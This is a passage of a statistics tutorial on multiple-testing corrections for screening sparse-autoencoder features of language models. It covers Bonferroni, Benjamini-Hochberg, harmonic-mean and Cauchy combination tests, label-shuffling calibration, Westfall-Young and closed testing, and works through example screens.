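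Absorption has the opposite effect, making features negatively correlated. As Karvonen and colleagues describe, a feature for words starting with S might fire on 95% of them and miss the rest because more specific features fire there instead. The general feature and the specific ones then tend not to fire together. But two rare features can't have a strongly negative correlation, since they would seldom fire together even if they were independent.

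Strong negative correlations require features that fire often. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that features firing on more than 10% of tokens tend to form pairs with nearly opposite directions. Most of those firing on over 30% of tokens had a partner with an antipodality score above 0.9, where 1 means exactly opposite. The two features in such a pair cover the positive and negative sides of one direction, so when one is active the other is usually off.

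Encoders that keep only the $k$ most active features on each token also introduce negative dependence between features. The number of features firing on each token is fixed, so its variance is zero. If all $L$ features fire equally often, the average correlation between pairs must therefore be $-1/(L-1)$. For 16,384 features that is −0.00006, too small to matter by itself.

The BatchTopK variant keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so whether a feature fires on one prompt can depend on the other prompts in the batch. If a team processes its toxic texts in one batch and its clean texts in another, the activation cut-offs may differ between the classes and create associations unrelated to toxicity. Shuffling the labels afterwards would not remove these associations. Levinson avoided this dependence by fixing a firing threshold for each feature in advance.

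### Small correlations between tokens, larger ones between prompts

Levinson measured co-firing in a dictionary of 20,480 features for GPT-2 large on 35 million tokens. The average absolute phi coefficient across about 209 million pairs was 0.0023. Small groups of features could still be strongly correlated, because if every feature had ten partners with a correlation of 0.5, they would add only 0.00024 to the average.

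These figures are for single tokens, while the screen compares whole prompts. Features for commas and full stops never fire on the same token, but most long texts activate both. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) measured correlations between 258 features of a driving model across 106,360 scenes, a unit closer to a prompt. Linking every pair with a phi coefficient of at least 0.20 joined 238 of the features into a single connected cluster. Each of these correlates fairly strongly with at least one other, though most pairs within the cluster may be only weakly correlated. The dictionary had only 384 features, so its correlations may not be typical of a language model's.

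Differences in prompt length can produce correlations among features across an entire dictionary. Suppose half of the prompts have 100 tokens and half have 300, and two unrelated features each fire on one token in 500 at random. Each then fires on 18% of the short prompts and 45% of the long ones, so their correlation across prompts is 0.08. For features that fire on one token in 5,000, the correlation is 0.01. The average correlation in a screen depends on how much the prompts vary in length and how often the features fire, so a team has to measure it on its own prompts.

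### What the correlations mean for each method

Bonferroni requires no assumption about dependence. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, argues that the complicated dependence among roughly 10,000 SAE features rules out procedures that assume positive regression dependence, as the usual proof for BH does. Features that tend not to activate together do violate that assumption in one-sided tests. How far the false discovery rate (FDR) under BH can then exceed its target depends on the kind of dependence. In the known cases with normal test statistics, the excess is modest and the models are contrived, but under the least favourable dependence the FDR for 16,384 features can be about ten times its target. Even when BH meets its target, correlation makes the proportion of false discoveries in a single list unpredictable.

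For the CCT, the size of the correlation matters more. If one common factor gave every pair of features a correlation of 0.0023, Ota's approximation would give an error rate of about 5.1% for a one-sided test at the 5% level. At a correlation of about 0.10, the error rate can exceed 15%, and text length alone can bring frequently firing features close to that correlation. Liu and Xie's theorem for a growing number of tests does not rule out such error rates, because it concerns far smaller values of $\alpha$. The calibrated HMP can also reject too often when correlations are moderate, because it assumes independence.

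Correlation also affects whether the combinations have more power than Bonferroni. With normal test statistics, the advantage vanishes as $\alpha$ shrinks. But when Gui, Jiang and Wang simulated such statistics at ordinary significance levels, the combinations had more power, particularly when most tests had real effects.

The results were very different for test statistics that tend to be extreme together, which Gui, Jiang and Wang simulated with a heavy-tailed $t$ distribution (two degrees of freedom). With five tests and a correlation of 0.99, Bonferroni's error rate at the 5% level fell to 1.2%, while the CCT's stayed at 5.0%. The greatest difference in power was close to 100 percentage points in some settings and did not shrink at a level of 0.0005. In real data on schizophrenia, where neighbouring genetic variants are highly correlated, the combinations identified 25% more genes than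 Bonferroni.

Most pairs of features in a large screen probably resemble the normal case, because their statistics average over many prompts. Near-duplicates are the exception. Suppose five coffee features fire on the same prompts and all have a p-value of $10^{-5}$, while the other p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Bonferroni gives 0.16 and does not reject. The HMP is 0.025, below its threshold of 0.031, and the CCT gives 0.033, so both reject at the 5% level. The Simes p-value is also 0.033, so BH lists all five features, and the HMP and CCT detect nothing here that BH misses.

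### Calibration against shuffled labels

Label shuffling gives a global test with the correct error rate without any model of the correlations. It works as follows:

1. Run the model and the SAE once, and store one activation for each feature on each prompt.
2. Compute a summary of the whole screen with the real labels. This can be the HMP, the Cauchy statistic $T$, the Simes p-value or the largest single test statistic.
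3. Shuffle the labels among the prompts, recompute the result for every feature, and compute the summary again. Repeat this $B$ times.
4. Count the number $b$ of shuffles whose summary is at least as extreme as the real one, and report $(b+1)/(B+1)$.

A shuffle moves only the labels and keeps all 16,384 activations of a prompt together. Near-duplicate features therefore stay near-duplicates, opposite features still rarely activate together, and long prompts still activate more features. The shuffled summaries show what the screen would produce with these correlations if the labels were unrelated to the activations. Shuffling the labels separately for each feature would not preserve the dependence among features, because two identical features would then get different p-values.

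The p-values in the summary no longer have to be accurate, because the team applies the same formula to the real and the shuffled labels. An error in a normal approximation may reduce the power of the global test but can't raise its error rate.

About 1,000 shuffles are enough because the team needs only one p-value, at an ordinary significance level. With 999 shuffles, the test rejects at the 5% level when at most 49 of them give a summary at least as extreme as the real one. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, it rejects at most 5% of the time. A p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.007 from the random choice of shuffles, so a borderline result may change if the team reshuffles. Testing each feature separately at the Bonferroni threshold would take more than 300 times as many shuffles.

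Shuffling the labels takes little computation. For 4,000 prompts and 16,384 features, the stored activations take up about 260 megabytes, and a single matrix multiplication with about 66 billion multiply-and-add steps gives the firing counts for 1,000 shuffles. Fisher's p-value depends only on a feature's total firings and how many of them fall on toxic prompts, so the team can tabulate the possible values once and look them up. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses shuffled labels to test whether a model has seen a benchmark in training, computes the label-independent part only once, so its 1,000 shuffles take about $10^{11}$ operations, or seconds on a laptop.

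Liu and Xie reported that permutation took nearly 12 days, compared with 10 seconds for the CCT. They were testing 15,279 genes separately and needed very small p-values, so they used at least a million permutations for each gene. A global 5% test of one dictionary takes much less computation because it is a single test and doesn't need such small p-values.

### Shuffling what was actually sampled

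Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, applied label shuffling to a dictionary of about 32,000 features for Qwen3-1.7B. They compared completions in which the model used philosophical vocabulary to answer introspective questions with completions about practical tasks. The largest difference in mean activation for any feature was 31.55 with the real labels and averaged 1.43 over 200 shuffles.

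They did not divide each difference by the spread of all the differences in the same shuffle, because that spread is small when the labels are random, and dividing by it inflates the shuffled summaries. However, features with large activations dominate the raw differences, so a rare or weakly activated feature has little chance of producing the maximum, even if its association with the label is very clear. Taking the smallest p-value instead compares features more evenly.

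Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen drew 100 completions from each of 40 prompts but shuffled the completions individually. Completions of the same prompt share a topic, so the differences after shuffling were probably too small. If all 100 completions of a prompt had identical activations, shuffling whole prompts would increase the standard deviation of each difference about tenfold. The observed maximum was 22 times the shuffled average, so the result would probably still hold, but a weaker result might not.

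Prompts generated from templates need the same treatment, with all prompts from one template keeping a common label. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), for example, trained a classifier on a language model's internal states and tested it with 1,000 permutations. Each permutation drew one random relabelling for each group of related scenarios and applied it to every item in the group. Where the study had used the labels to choose a setting of the classifier, it repeated that choice inside every permutation. A team that picks the best of 28 layers should also pick the best layer again after every shuffle.

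A global test by shuffling labels can work even with 20 templates, ten per label, which are too few for any feature to reach the Bonferroni threshold. Suppose one feature fires on every prompt from the ten toxic templates and on no others, and only 500 features in the dictionary split the templates in half this cleanly. There are 184,756 possible labellings, so the chance that a shuffled labelling matches at least one of the 500 features is at most 500/184,756, or 0.27%. The smallest p-value in the screen is then significant. Bonferroni corrects for all 16,384 features, even though most of them could not produce so extreme a result under any labelling. Shuffling takes this into account.

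### Choosing the summary

All of these summaries have a valid error rate after shuffling, so a team should choose among them based on power, before seeing the results.

The minP procedure compares the smallest observed p-value with the smallest p-values obtained after shuffling the labels. Mandl and colleagues illustrate it with a study that linked breakfast cereal to the sex of babies (p = 0.0034). The study had tested many other foods, and when critics shuffled the babies' sex, at least one test had a p-value that small in about 28% of shuffles. The minP procedure usually has more power than Bonferroni because there are fewer separate chances of a small p-value when tests are correlated.

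For the CCT, a common factor has the opposite effect. With 16,384 features and a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, Ota's approximation implies that the 5% threshold for $T$ should be about 12 instead of 6.31. Shuffling the labels finds such a threshold automatically, but a real association then has to be stronger to exceed it. If the common factor is prompt length, shuffling labels only among prompts of similar length removes most of its effect. Even with shuffling, a few p-values near 1 can cancel the evidence from small ones in the CCT.

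Gui, Jiang and Wang found that the combinations outperformed a correctly calibrated minP test when real effects were numerous and the test statistics only weakly correlated. Liu and Xie, who also calibrated the methods by simulation before comparing their power on 20 to 60 tests, found that the Cauchy combination beat minP when real effects were not very sparse. minP is therefore a strong competitor in a dictionary where only a handful of features track the behaviour. Gui, Jiang and Wang considered it impractical in many applications because it requires knowing the dependence, but a team with stored activations and labels it can shuffle can calibrate minP without that knowledge.

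### Naming features with Westfall-Young

The minP procedure can also identify individual features. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young developed a step-down version that makes this slightly more powerful:

1. Sort the features by their real p-values, smallest first.
2. For the feature at rank $i$, find the smallest p-value in each shuffle among the features at ranks $i$ to $L$, leaving out those ranked above it.
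3. Count the shuffles in which this smallest p-value is at or below the feature's real p-value. Add one to the count and divide by $B+1$ to get the adjusted p-value.
4. If an adjusted p-value is smaller than the one before it, raise it to match.

The team can name every feature whose adjusted p-value is at most 0.05. One set of 1,000 shuffles is enough for the whole dictionary, because each feature is compared with the smallest p-value in each shuffle and the adjusted p-values only have to reach 0.05. Leaving out features already named adds little in a large dictionary, because after 200 have been named, 16,184 remain, about 1% fewer than at the start. Most of the gain over Holm comes from accounting for correlation and for features too rare to reach small p-values.

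Mandl and colleagues claim only weak control for the minP procedure, but naming features requires strong control. The usual proof of strong control assumes subset pivotality, meaning that the p-values of the unassociated features have the same joint distribution whether or not other features are associated with the behaviour. Shuffling satisfies this if the labels are independent of all the unassociated features taken together. Independence from each feature separately isn't enough, because two features could each fire equally often in both classes but fire together in only one.

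Suppose two features have a covariance of $C_1$ among the $n_1$ toxic prompts and $C_0$ among the $n_0$ clean ones. If neither is associated with the label, their differences in mean activation have a covariance of

$$\frac{C_1}{n_1} + \frac{C_0}{n_0} \quad \text{with the real labels, and about} \quad \frac{C_1}{n_0} + \frac{C_0}{n_1} \quad \text{after shuffling.}$$

The real and shuffled correlations of the test statistics match when the classes are the same size, but they can differ greatly with 100 toxic and 1,900 clean prompts. If two features have a correlation of 0.8 among clean prompts and 0 among toxic ones, with equal variances, the real correlation of their test statistics is 0.04, but after shuffling it is 0.76. If many features behaved like this, the dictionary would look more redundant in the shuffled data than it is, and the threshold would be too lenient. Balanced classes largely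 avoid this problem, so a team that plans to name individual features has good reason to collect equal numbers of prompts with and without the behaviour.

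## From "some feature" to a named group of features

After rejecting the global null, a team usually wants to narrow its claim to a group of features, such as the 40 whose descriptions mention insults. If the team chooses the group after looking at the p-values, it needs a method, such as closed testing, that accounts for every group it could have chosen.

### Closed testing on three features

Closed testing, which Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel introduced in 1976, starts with a level-$\alpha$ local test for every possible set of features. Each local test examines the hypothesis that no feature in its set is associated with the label. The procedure rejects the hypothesis for a set only if the local tests for that set and for every larger set containing it all reject.

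The table shows this applied to features A, B and C, which have p-values of 0.60, 0.03 and 0.03. The local tests are Simes tests at the 5% level.

| Set | Simes p-value | Local test rejects | Closed testing rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.045 | yes | yes |
| A, B | 0.060 | no | no |
| A, C | 0.060 | no | no |
| B, C | 0.030 | yes | yes |
| A | 0.600 | no | no |
| B | 0.030 | yes | no |
| C | 0.030 | yes | no |

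Feature B passes its own test, but it also belongs to the set A, B, which doesn't pass, so closed testing can't reject B alone. The same goes for C. The pair B, C passes, and so does the only larger set that contains it, the full one. The team can therefore claim that at least one of B and C is associated with the label, without knowing which. Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, argue that such a rejection is useful to researchers deciding what to follow up, though statisticians used to regard it as wasted.

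To prove strong control, let $T$ be the set of all features that have no association with the label. A claim about a set is false only if the whole set lies inside $T$, and closed testing can reject such a set only if the local test of $T$ rejects, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$. Every false claim requires this same event, so the bound holds no matter how many sets the team examines or when it chooses them. The team doesn't know $T$, so it needs a local test that is valid for any set of unassociated features.

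Three features form seven non-empty sets, while 16,384 features form about $10^{4932}$. *Hommel's Method for False Discovery Proportions* (Goeman, 2016) puts the practical limit at about 20 hypotheses without a shortcut.

### The shortcut for the harmonic mean

The HMP has a very simple shortcut. Let $w_R$ be the share of the total weight that belongs to a set $R$, which is $|R|/L$ when the weights are equal, and let $\mathring{p}_R$ be the harmonic mean of the p-values in $R$. The set is significant if

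$$\mathring{p}_R \le \alpha_L\, w_R,$$

where $\alpha_L$ is the Landau threshold for all $L$ tests, or 0.0307 for 16,384 features. With equal weights, this is the same as requiring

$$\sum_{i \in R} \frac{1}{p_i} \ge \frac{L}{\alpha_L} \approx 534{,}000.$$

The required sum is the same for a group of five features as for the whole dictionary. Reciprocals are positive, so adding features to a group can only increase its sum. If any group inside $T$ reaches 534,000, then $T$ does too. If the features are independent, this happens at most 5% of the time, because even a full dictionary of unassociated features would reach that sum only 5% of the time. A team can therefore search as many groups as it likes. If the features are correlated, the guarantee depends on how accurate the threshold $\alpha_L$ remains. The same argument works with the stricter threshold of 0.0038, which is valid under any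 dependence.

The tutorial for the harmonicmeanp R package uses the rule to search a genetic study of neuroticism with 6.5 million variants. Chromosome 12 is significant, and so is its second half, but no single variant is. The smallest significant window centred on the strongest variant spans 37 million DNA bases and contains 125,164 variants, so many genes could be responsible. The tutorial analyses only one chromosome but sets $L$ to the number of variants in the whole study. Likewise, a team that screens 28 layers and reports on one must set $L$ to the number of features in all 28.

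The smallest significant group in a screen always consists of the features with the smallest p-values, and some of them may be noise. In the earlier example of five coffee features with p-values of $10^{-5}$, the reciprocals add up to 500,000. This is just short of the threshold for significance, so the coffee features become significant only in a group that also includes a few unassociated features.

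### The 2019 correction and the price of flexibility

Wilson's original article compared $\mathring{p}_R$ with $\alpha_{|R|} w_R$, using the threshold for the group's size instead of the threshold for all $L$ tests. Smaller groups have more lenient thresholds. For 40 features, $\alpha_{|R|}$ is about 0.038, and the reciprocals of the p-values would have to sum to only 435,000.

Wilson (2019), in *Updated correction*, explained that this reasoning works only for groups that the researcher selects in advance and that don't overlap. For freely chosen groups, it doesn't give strong control at the stated level. The correction also reported a second error, in which the software converted a group's HMP into a calibrated p-value before dividing by $w_R$ instead of after. Version 2.0 of the package fixed only the first error, and version 3.0 fixed both. Researchers who had used an older version could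 still claim weak control if the test of all their p-values together was significant.

The corrected rule sets a stricter threshold than Bonferroni for naming a single feature. With 16,384 features, the feature's p-value must be at most $\alpha_L/L = 1.9 \times 10^{-6}$, compared with $3.05 \times 10^{-6}$ under Bonferroni. Goeman, Rosenblatt and Nichols pointed out this drawback in their 2019 letter. Wilson agreed that the HMP gains power for groups by losing power for individual hypotheses.

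*Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2011) describes a more general version of this trade-off. In closed testing, Bonferroni-type local tests tend to be the most powerful for naming single hypotheses, although they are usually considered the least powerful for testing a whole set. More powerful combined tests are better for establishing how many real effects a set contains. Holm therefore suits a team that mainly wants to name individual features.

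### Closed testing with the Cauchy statistic

The HMP shortcut doesn't work for the CCT because a p-value above 0.5 adds a negative term to the Cauchy sum. A group can therefore have a large sum while a larger set containing it has a small one, so the larger sets need checking.

Fortunately, the team needs to check only one larger set of each size. If a test adds up transformed p-values with equal weights, the hardest set to reject consists of the group plus the largest p-values outside it. *Aggregating Dependent Signals with Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests* uses this fact to reduce closed testing of all single features to at most $L^2$ combined p-values. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale simultaneous inference under dependence*, extend the method to any group. With $J_k$ for the $k$ largest p-values outside a group $S$, the p-value of $S$ after closed testing is

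$$\bar{p}(S) = \max_{0 \le k \le L - |S|} p(S \cup J_k).$$

Once the p-values are sorted, the computing time grows linearly with $L$. Unequal weights need a different method, and *Too Many, Too Improbable* (2021) gives a shortcut for a class of tests that can treat p-values differently.

The larger set that is hardest to reject consists of the five coffee features and every feature with a p-value above about 0.04. Its combined Cauchy p-value is 0.041, so closed testing rejects the coffee group at the 5% level. Full closed testing with the HMP also rejects it. The simple HMP rule doesn't, because it leaves out the reciprocals of the p-values outside the group, which add up to a useful amount in a large dictionary.

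With the Cauchy combination, a single p-value near 1 anywhere in the dictionary can prevent the team from rejecting a group, even one that excludes that feature. If some other feature has a p-value of 0.999999, its term is −318,000, while the five coffee features together contribute only 159,000. Closed testing can reject the coffee group only if it also rejects the set that combines them, and that set's sum is negative. The half-Cauchy version avoids this problem and allows a simple rule like the HMP's.

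### How many features in a group are associated

Goeman and Solari showed that closed testing also gives a lower bound on the number of real associations in any group. The bound is the size of the group minus the size of its largest subset that closed testing does not reject. If the procedure has made no false rejection, it hasn't rejected the set of unassociated features in the group, so that set can't be larger than the largest unrejected subset. In the three-feature example, the largest unrejected subset of the group of B and C has one member, so at least one of B and C is associated with the label. These bounds hold for all groups at once with 95% confidence.

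For Simes local tests, Goeman, Meijer and colleagues (2016), in *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, derived an exact formula. Let $h$ be the size of the largest set in the whole dictionary that closed testing does not reject. The lower bound for a group $S$ is

$$d(S) = \max_{1 \le u \le |S|} \bigl(1 - u + \#\{i \in S : h\,p_i \le u\alpha\}\bigr).$$

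In the coffee example, $h$ is 16,382 and $h\,p_i/\alpha$ is about 3.3 for each coffee feature, so all five count once $u$ reaches 4. The bound is then $1 - 4 + 5 = 2$. At least two of the coffee features are associated with the label, although none passes Bonferroni. Closed testing with the HMP or the CCT guarantees only that at least one of them is.

The bounds also help with the earlier toxicity screen, in which BH listed 190 swear-word features and about ten false discoveries. The bound is 190 for the full list of 200. For the ten that remain without the swear-word features, it is 0, assuming the unassociated p-values are spread evenly.

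Goeman and colleagues also connect the bounds to BH. The bound for the dictionary is at least one exactly when BH at level $\alpha$ selects at least one feature, and the bound for any group never exceeds the number of BH discoveries in it. They show that running BH at level $q\alpha$ gives a list in which, with confidence $1-\alpha$, the proportion of false discoveries is at most $q$. For example, a team that runs BH at 0.005 can be 95% confident that at most 10% of its list is false. Unlike the usual FDR guarantee, this applies to the team's own list.

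These results require the Simes test to be valid for the set of unassociated features. *Permutation-Based True Discovery Guarantee by Sum Tests* (2021) uses permutation to compute similar bounds for tests that sum a score over features. This suits a team that can shuffle its labels, although unequal class sizes can distort the correlations, as they can for Westfall-Young.

The bounds are most useful for large groups. In Goeman's example of 240 lymphoma patients and 7,399 genes, Bonferroni, Holm and two related methods each selected four genes, while BH selected 72. Goeman and colleagues proved that, with independent p-values and enough signal, the share of hypotheses that FWER methods can individually identify shrinks towards zero as the number of tests grows, whereas the lower bounds grow as fast as the number of tests. A team with a large dictionary may therefore be able to show that most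 of a group of 200 features is associated with a behaviour, even if it can identify only a few of them individually.

### Groups fixed before the screen

A team can avoid much of this cost by fixing its groups in advance. It could cluster features with similar decoder directions, for instance, or group them by their descriptions. It then works in two stages:

1. Combine the p-values within each group into one, using the HMP, the CCT or Simes.
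2. Apply Holm or BH to the group p-values.

The HMP's size-based thresholds are appropriate here because the team isn't choosing groups after seeing the results. Suppose it divides 16,384 features into 300 clusters of about 55, and the five coffee features share a cluster. The HMP of that cluster is about $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$, and multiplying by 300 gives 0.033, so the cluster is significant under Holm. Applying Bonferroni to the smallest p-value in the cluster would give 0.16. The reciprocals of a cluster's p-values have to add up to about 330,000 instead of 534,000. If the team tested only one group of 40 features, the sum would only have to reach 1,060.

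Controlling the error rate requires that the clusters be chosen without using the labels, but not that they be meaningful. Clusters based on decoder directions may be poor guides to which features fire together, but that only reduces power and makes the results harder to interpret. A team that tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the one with the best results is using the labels to choose the clusters.

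The group p-values also have to be accurate at very small levels. With 300 groups, the first step of Holm tests each at 0.05/300, or 0.00017. The HMP and the CCT suit such levels because their theoretical guarantees are for small $\alpha$. Calibrating the groups by shuffling would need at least 5,999 shuffles. About 1,000 are enough if the team instead applies the Westfall-Young procedure to the group p-values.

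Holm works with any dependence among the groups, even if they overlap. BH needs independence or PRDS among the group p-values themselves, and Benjamini and Yekutieli's theorem doesn't show that combined p-values have this property whenever the original ones do. Their correction for arbitrary dependence divides $q$ by 6.3 for 300 groups, compared with 10.3 for 16,384 features. The FDR now applies to groups, so a group with one associated feature and 54 unassociated ones is a true discovery. A list of 20 groups with an FDR of 5% may therefore still contain mostly unassociated features.

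To name features within the significant groups, the team can use Bonferroni twice. It tests each of the $G$ groups at $\alpha/G$, then tests the features in each significant group $R$ at $\alpha/(G|R|)$. A group with no associated features leads to a false claim only if its group test rejects, which has probability at most $\alpha/G$. If a group has some associated features, the claim about the group is true, and the chance of naming an unassociated member is again at most $\alpha/G$. Summing over the groups, the probability of any false claim is at most $\alpha$. When the groups are the same size, the threshold for a feature is $\alpha/L$, as in ordinary Bonferroni, so adding claims about groups doesn't make the feature tests stricter.

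### Several layers, dictionaries or behaviours

Layers can serve as groups in the same way. With 28 layers, Holm's method identifies at least one if the smallest layer p-value is at most 0.05/28, or about 0.0018. The method remains valid even though neighbouring layers carry much of the same information. It also remains valid when two of the groups are dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same layer, which may contain many of the same features.

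Testing several behaviours also enlarges the family, and running BH separately for each behaviour has the same problem as running it separately for each layer. For ten behaviours, the team can instead compute one global p-value for each and correct across the ten. Holm is a sensible choice because its first rejection requires only that the smallest p-value be at most 0.005. BH's dependence condition is harder to justify, particularly when each prompt shows exactly one of the behaviours, because the labels are then negatively correlated.

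Running BH once on all 163,840 p-values is another option, but it controls the FDR only for the pooled list. If one behaviour has hundreds of strongly associated features, those features can lead to false discoveries for a rarer behaviour, as the swear-word features did in the toxicity screen.

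## One screen of 16,384 features under every procedure

Given the same 16,384 p-values, one procedure can select many features and another none. Three screens with made-up numbers show how this happens.

- In the graded screen, the 200 smallest p-values rise in proportion to their rank. The $i$-th smallest is $0.08i/L$, so they run from $4.9 \times 10^{-6}$ to 0.00098. The other features have p-values spaced evenly from there up to 1.
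- In the single-feature screen, one feature has a p-value of $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$, and the others have p-values spaced evenly between 0 and 1.
- In the plateau screen, the 200 smallest p-values all equal 0.001, and the others are again spaced evenly from there up to 1.

The evenly spaced p-values always stop one step short of 1, because a p-value of exactly 1 would make the Cauchy statistic minus infinity. The table gives the global p-value from each procedure and the number of features that BH lists.

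| Procedure | Graded | Single feature | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.080 | 0.041 | 1 |
| Simes | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.082 |
| Features BH lists at $q = 0.05$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Features BH lists at $q = 0.10$ | 204 | 1 | 203 |
| HMP before calibration | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.053 |
| HMP, calibrated | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.13 |
| CCT | 0.014 | 0.041 | 0.11 |
| Simes, corrected for any dependence | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
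| HMP, corrected for any dependence | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

### Evidence graded over 200 features

If no feature were associated with the behaviour, about 16 of the 16,384 p-values would fall below 0.00098. The graded screen has 200. With independent features, this excess would be overwhelming evidence that some of the associations are real, yet BH at $q = 0.05$ lists nothing. BH lists features only if the estimated share of false discoveries is at most 5% at some rank. At rank 200 the estimate is 16 out of 200, or 8%, and it is also 8% at every earlier rank. Software would report an adjusted p-value of 0.08 for all 200 features.

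At $q = 0.10$, BH lists those 200 and the next four. A team that tries 0.10 whenever the list at 0.05 is empty is in effect running BH at 0.10. Its chance of a non-empty list when no feature is associated with the behaviour can be as high as 10%.

The HMP adds up the evidence from all 200. Their reciprocals sum to

$$\frac{L}{0.08}\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{200}\right) = 204{,}800 \times 5.88 \approx 1.20 \text{ million},$$

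and the other 16,184 features contribute about 0.11 million. Dividing 16,384 by the total gives an HMP of 0.012, well below the threshold of 0.0307. The smallest p-value supplies only 16% of the sum. The Cauchy statistic is 22.3, and the CCT also rejects easily.

The HMP and the Simes p-value differ most when the individual p-values are proportional to their rank. Here the Simes p-value is 6.4 times the HMP, and the maximum possible ratio is 10.3. The calibrated HMP would still reject if the factor of 0.08 were as high as about 0.22, while BH rejects only if it is 0.05 or less.

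Neither combination can identify an individual feature in this screen, because even the smallest p-value, $4.9 \times 10^{-6}$, misses the Bonferroni threshold, but both can show that a group contains at least one associated feature. For the ten smallest p-values, the simple HMP rule gives $0.08/2.93 = 0.027$, which is below the threshold of 0.0307, so it rejects the hypothesis that none of the ten features is associated with the behaviour. The eight smallest are enough for the rule to reject. Full closed testing, which also uses the p-values outside the group, narrows the group to the five smallest with the HMP and the four smallest with the CCT. These are few enough for the team to retest on new prompts.

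The HMP's calibrated p-value of 0.015 assumes that the features are independent. If correlation made an HMP this small more than about 3.3 times as likely, the result would no longer be significant at the 5% level. Corrected to be valid under any dependence, the HMP gives 0.16. Bonferroni is also valid under any dependence and gives a smaller p-value, 0.08, but neither test rejects. A team that wants to rely on the HMP here should calibrate it by shuffling the labels.

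Real data can look like the graded screen. Chen and colleagues took 3,170 p-values from a comparison of gene expression in two types of hereditary breast tumour, repeatedly removed the smallest, and recorded when each combined test stopped being significant at the 5% level. With thresholds for independent tests, Simes lost significance after about 20 removals, the CCT after about 70 and the HMP after about 110. With thresholds valid under any dependence, every method lost significance after one or two removals. The evidence therefore extended well beyond the few smallest p-values, but using it required an assumption about dependence. The counts are not numbers of discoveries, because the procedure doesn't generally control the FWER.

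### One strong feature

In the single-feature screen, the Bonferroni-adjusted p-value is $16{,}384 \times 2.5 \times 10^{-6} = 0.041$. Bonferroni rejects the global null and identifies the feature, and BH selects only that same feature. Since Bonferroni is valid under any dependence, the team can make its strongest possible claim without knowing how its features are correlated.

The HMP narrowly rejects the global null. The strong feature contributes 400,000 to the sum of reciprocal p-values and the noise contributes 168,000, giving an HMP of 0.029 and a calibrated p-value of 0.045. Evenly spaced noise cancels exactly in the Cauchy sum, so the CCT gives 0.041, the same as Bonferroni.

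Real noise p-values are unevenly spaced, which matters most for the CCT. If the other 16,383 p-values are independent and uniform, together they add almost exactly one standard Cauchy variable to $T$. The strong feature contributes 7.77, and $T$ must exceed 6.31, so the test fails whenever the noise contributes less than −1.46, which happens in 19% of screens. The calibrated HMP fails in about 2%, because its noise terms are never negative. Bonferroni and BH never fail here, because noise can't raise the smallest p-value.

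The combinations can't identify the feature on its own either. Its p-value is above the simple HMP rule's single-feature threshold of $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$. The smallest group that the rule can declare significant contains the strong feature and about 2,000 noise features, so it is useless as a description of what the screen found. Closed testing with the CCT gives the feature a p-value of 0.055.

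In the genetic study of neuroticism, Wilson found that combining p-values helped most where the top variants had similar p-values, as on chromosome 9, and least where one variant had a much smaller p-value than the others, as on chromosome 3. Wilson concluded that it might be impossible to improve on Bonferroni for "needle-in-a-haystack" problems.

Liu and Xie's results for Crohn's disease are similar. For the gene IL23R, which has 22 variants in the data, the permutation-calibrated minimum-p test gave a p-value of $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$, and the CCT gave $5.8 \times 10^{-7}$. For OR2AT4, a weaker candidate with five variants, the CCT gave the smaller p-value, $6.1 \times 10^{-5}$ against $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$. After correction across all genes, IL23R was significant with both tests and OR2AT4 with neither.

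### Two hundred equal p-values

The plateau screen has about as many small p-values as the graded screen but no very small ones, and its Simes p-value is almost the same. Its 200 features at 0.001 contribute 200,000 to the sum of reciprocals, a sixth of what the graded features contribute. The calibrated HMP is 0.13 and the CCT p-value is 0.11, so neither combination rejects at 0.05 or 0.10. BH lists no features at $q = 0.05$ and 203 at $q = 0.10$.

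Lowering the plateau from 0.001 to 0.0006 makes the tests disagree at the 5% level. The Simes p-value falls to 0.049 and BH lists all 200 features, while the calibrated HMP is 0.065 and the CCT p-value is 0.057. The combinations therefore do better than BH when the p-values keep getting smaller towards the top of the ranking, but not always when evidence is spread over many features.

None of these tests rejects when 200 features have p-values of 0.001, even though chance would produce only about 16. A test that counted p-values of 0.001 or less and assumed independence would almost certainly reject. But if the 200 features are near-duplicates that fire on the same prompts, they amount to a single test with a p-value of 0.001, and the best of thousands of unrelated features will often do that well by chance. A team can distinguish these situations by shuffling the labels, but not from the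 p-values alone. If it expects many moderate effects, it could choose the count as its test statistic in advance.

### A ratio that separates BH from the HMP

For a dictionary of this size, the HMP test is more lenient than the Simes test at the 5% level when the Simes p-value is more than 0.05/0.0307, or 1.63, times the HMP.

If the ratio of the Simes p-value to the HMP is above 1.63, the HMP test rejects whenever BH lists at least one feature. If the ratio is below 1.63, BH lists at least one feature whenever the HMP test rejects. The ratio is 6.4 in the graded screen, 1.4 in the single-feature screen and 1.6 in the plateau screen.

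The constructed screens exaggerate the practical difference because all of them are close to the thresholds. Chen and colleagues simulated 50 and 200 one-sided tests at the 1% level, with a few strong effects, more moderate ones, or weak effects in every test. Simes, the HMP and the CCT all detected the effects well, and Simes was only slightly more conservative than the other two. Simes kept its error rate at 1% for every positive correlation they tried, whereas the HMP and the CCT could exceed it.

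How often a team meets a graded screen depends on its features and significance level. *Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence* proves a condition for combinations like the HMP to keep a power advantage over Bonferroni as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero with a fixed number of tests. Very small p-values must tend to occur together, and the real effects must not be extremely sparse. Stronger dependence increases the advantage.

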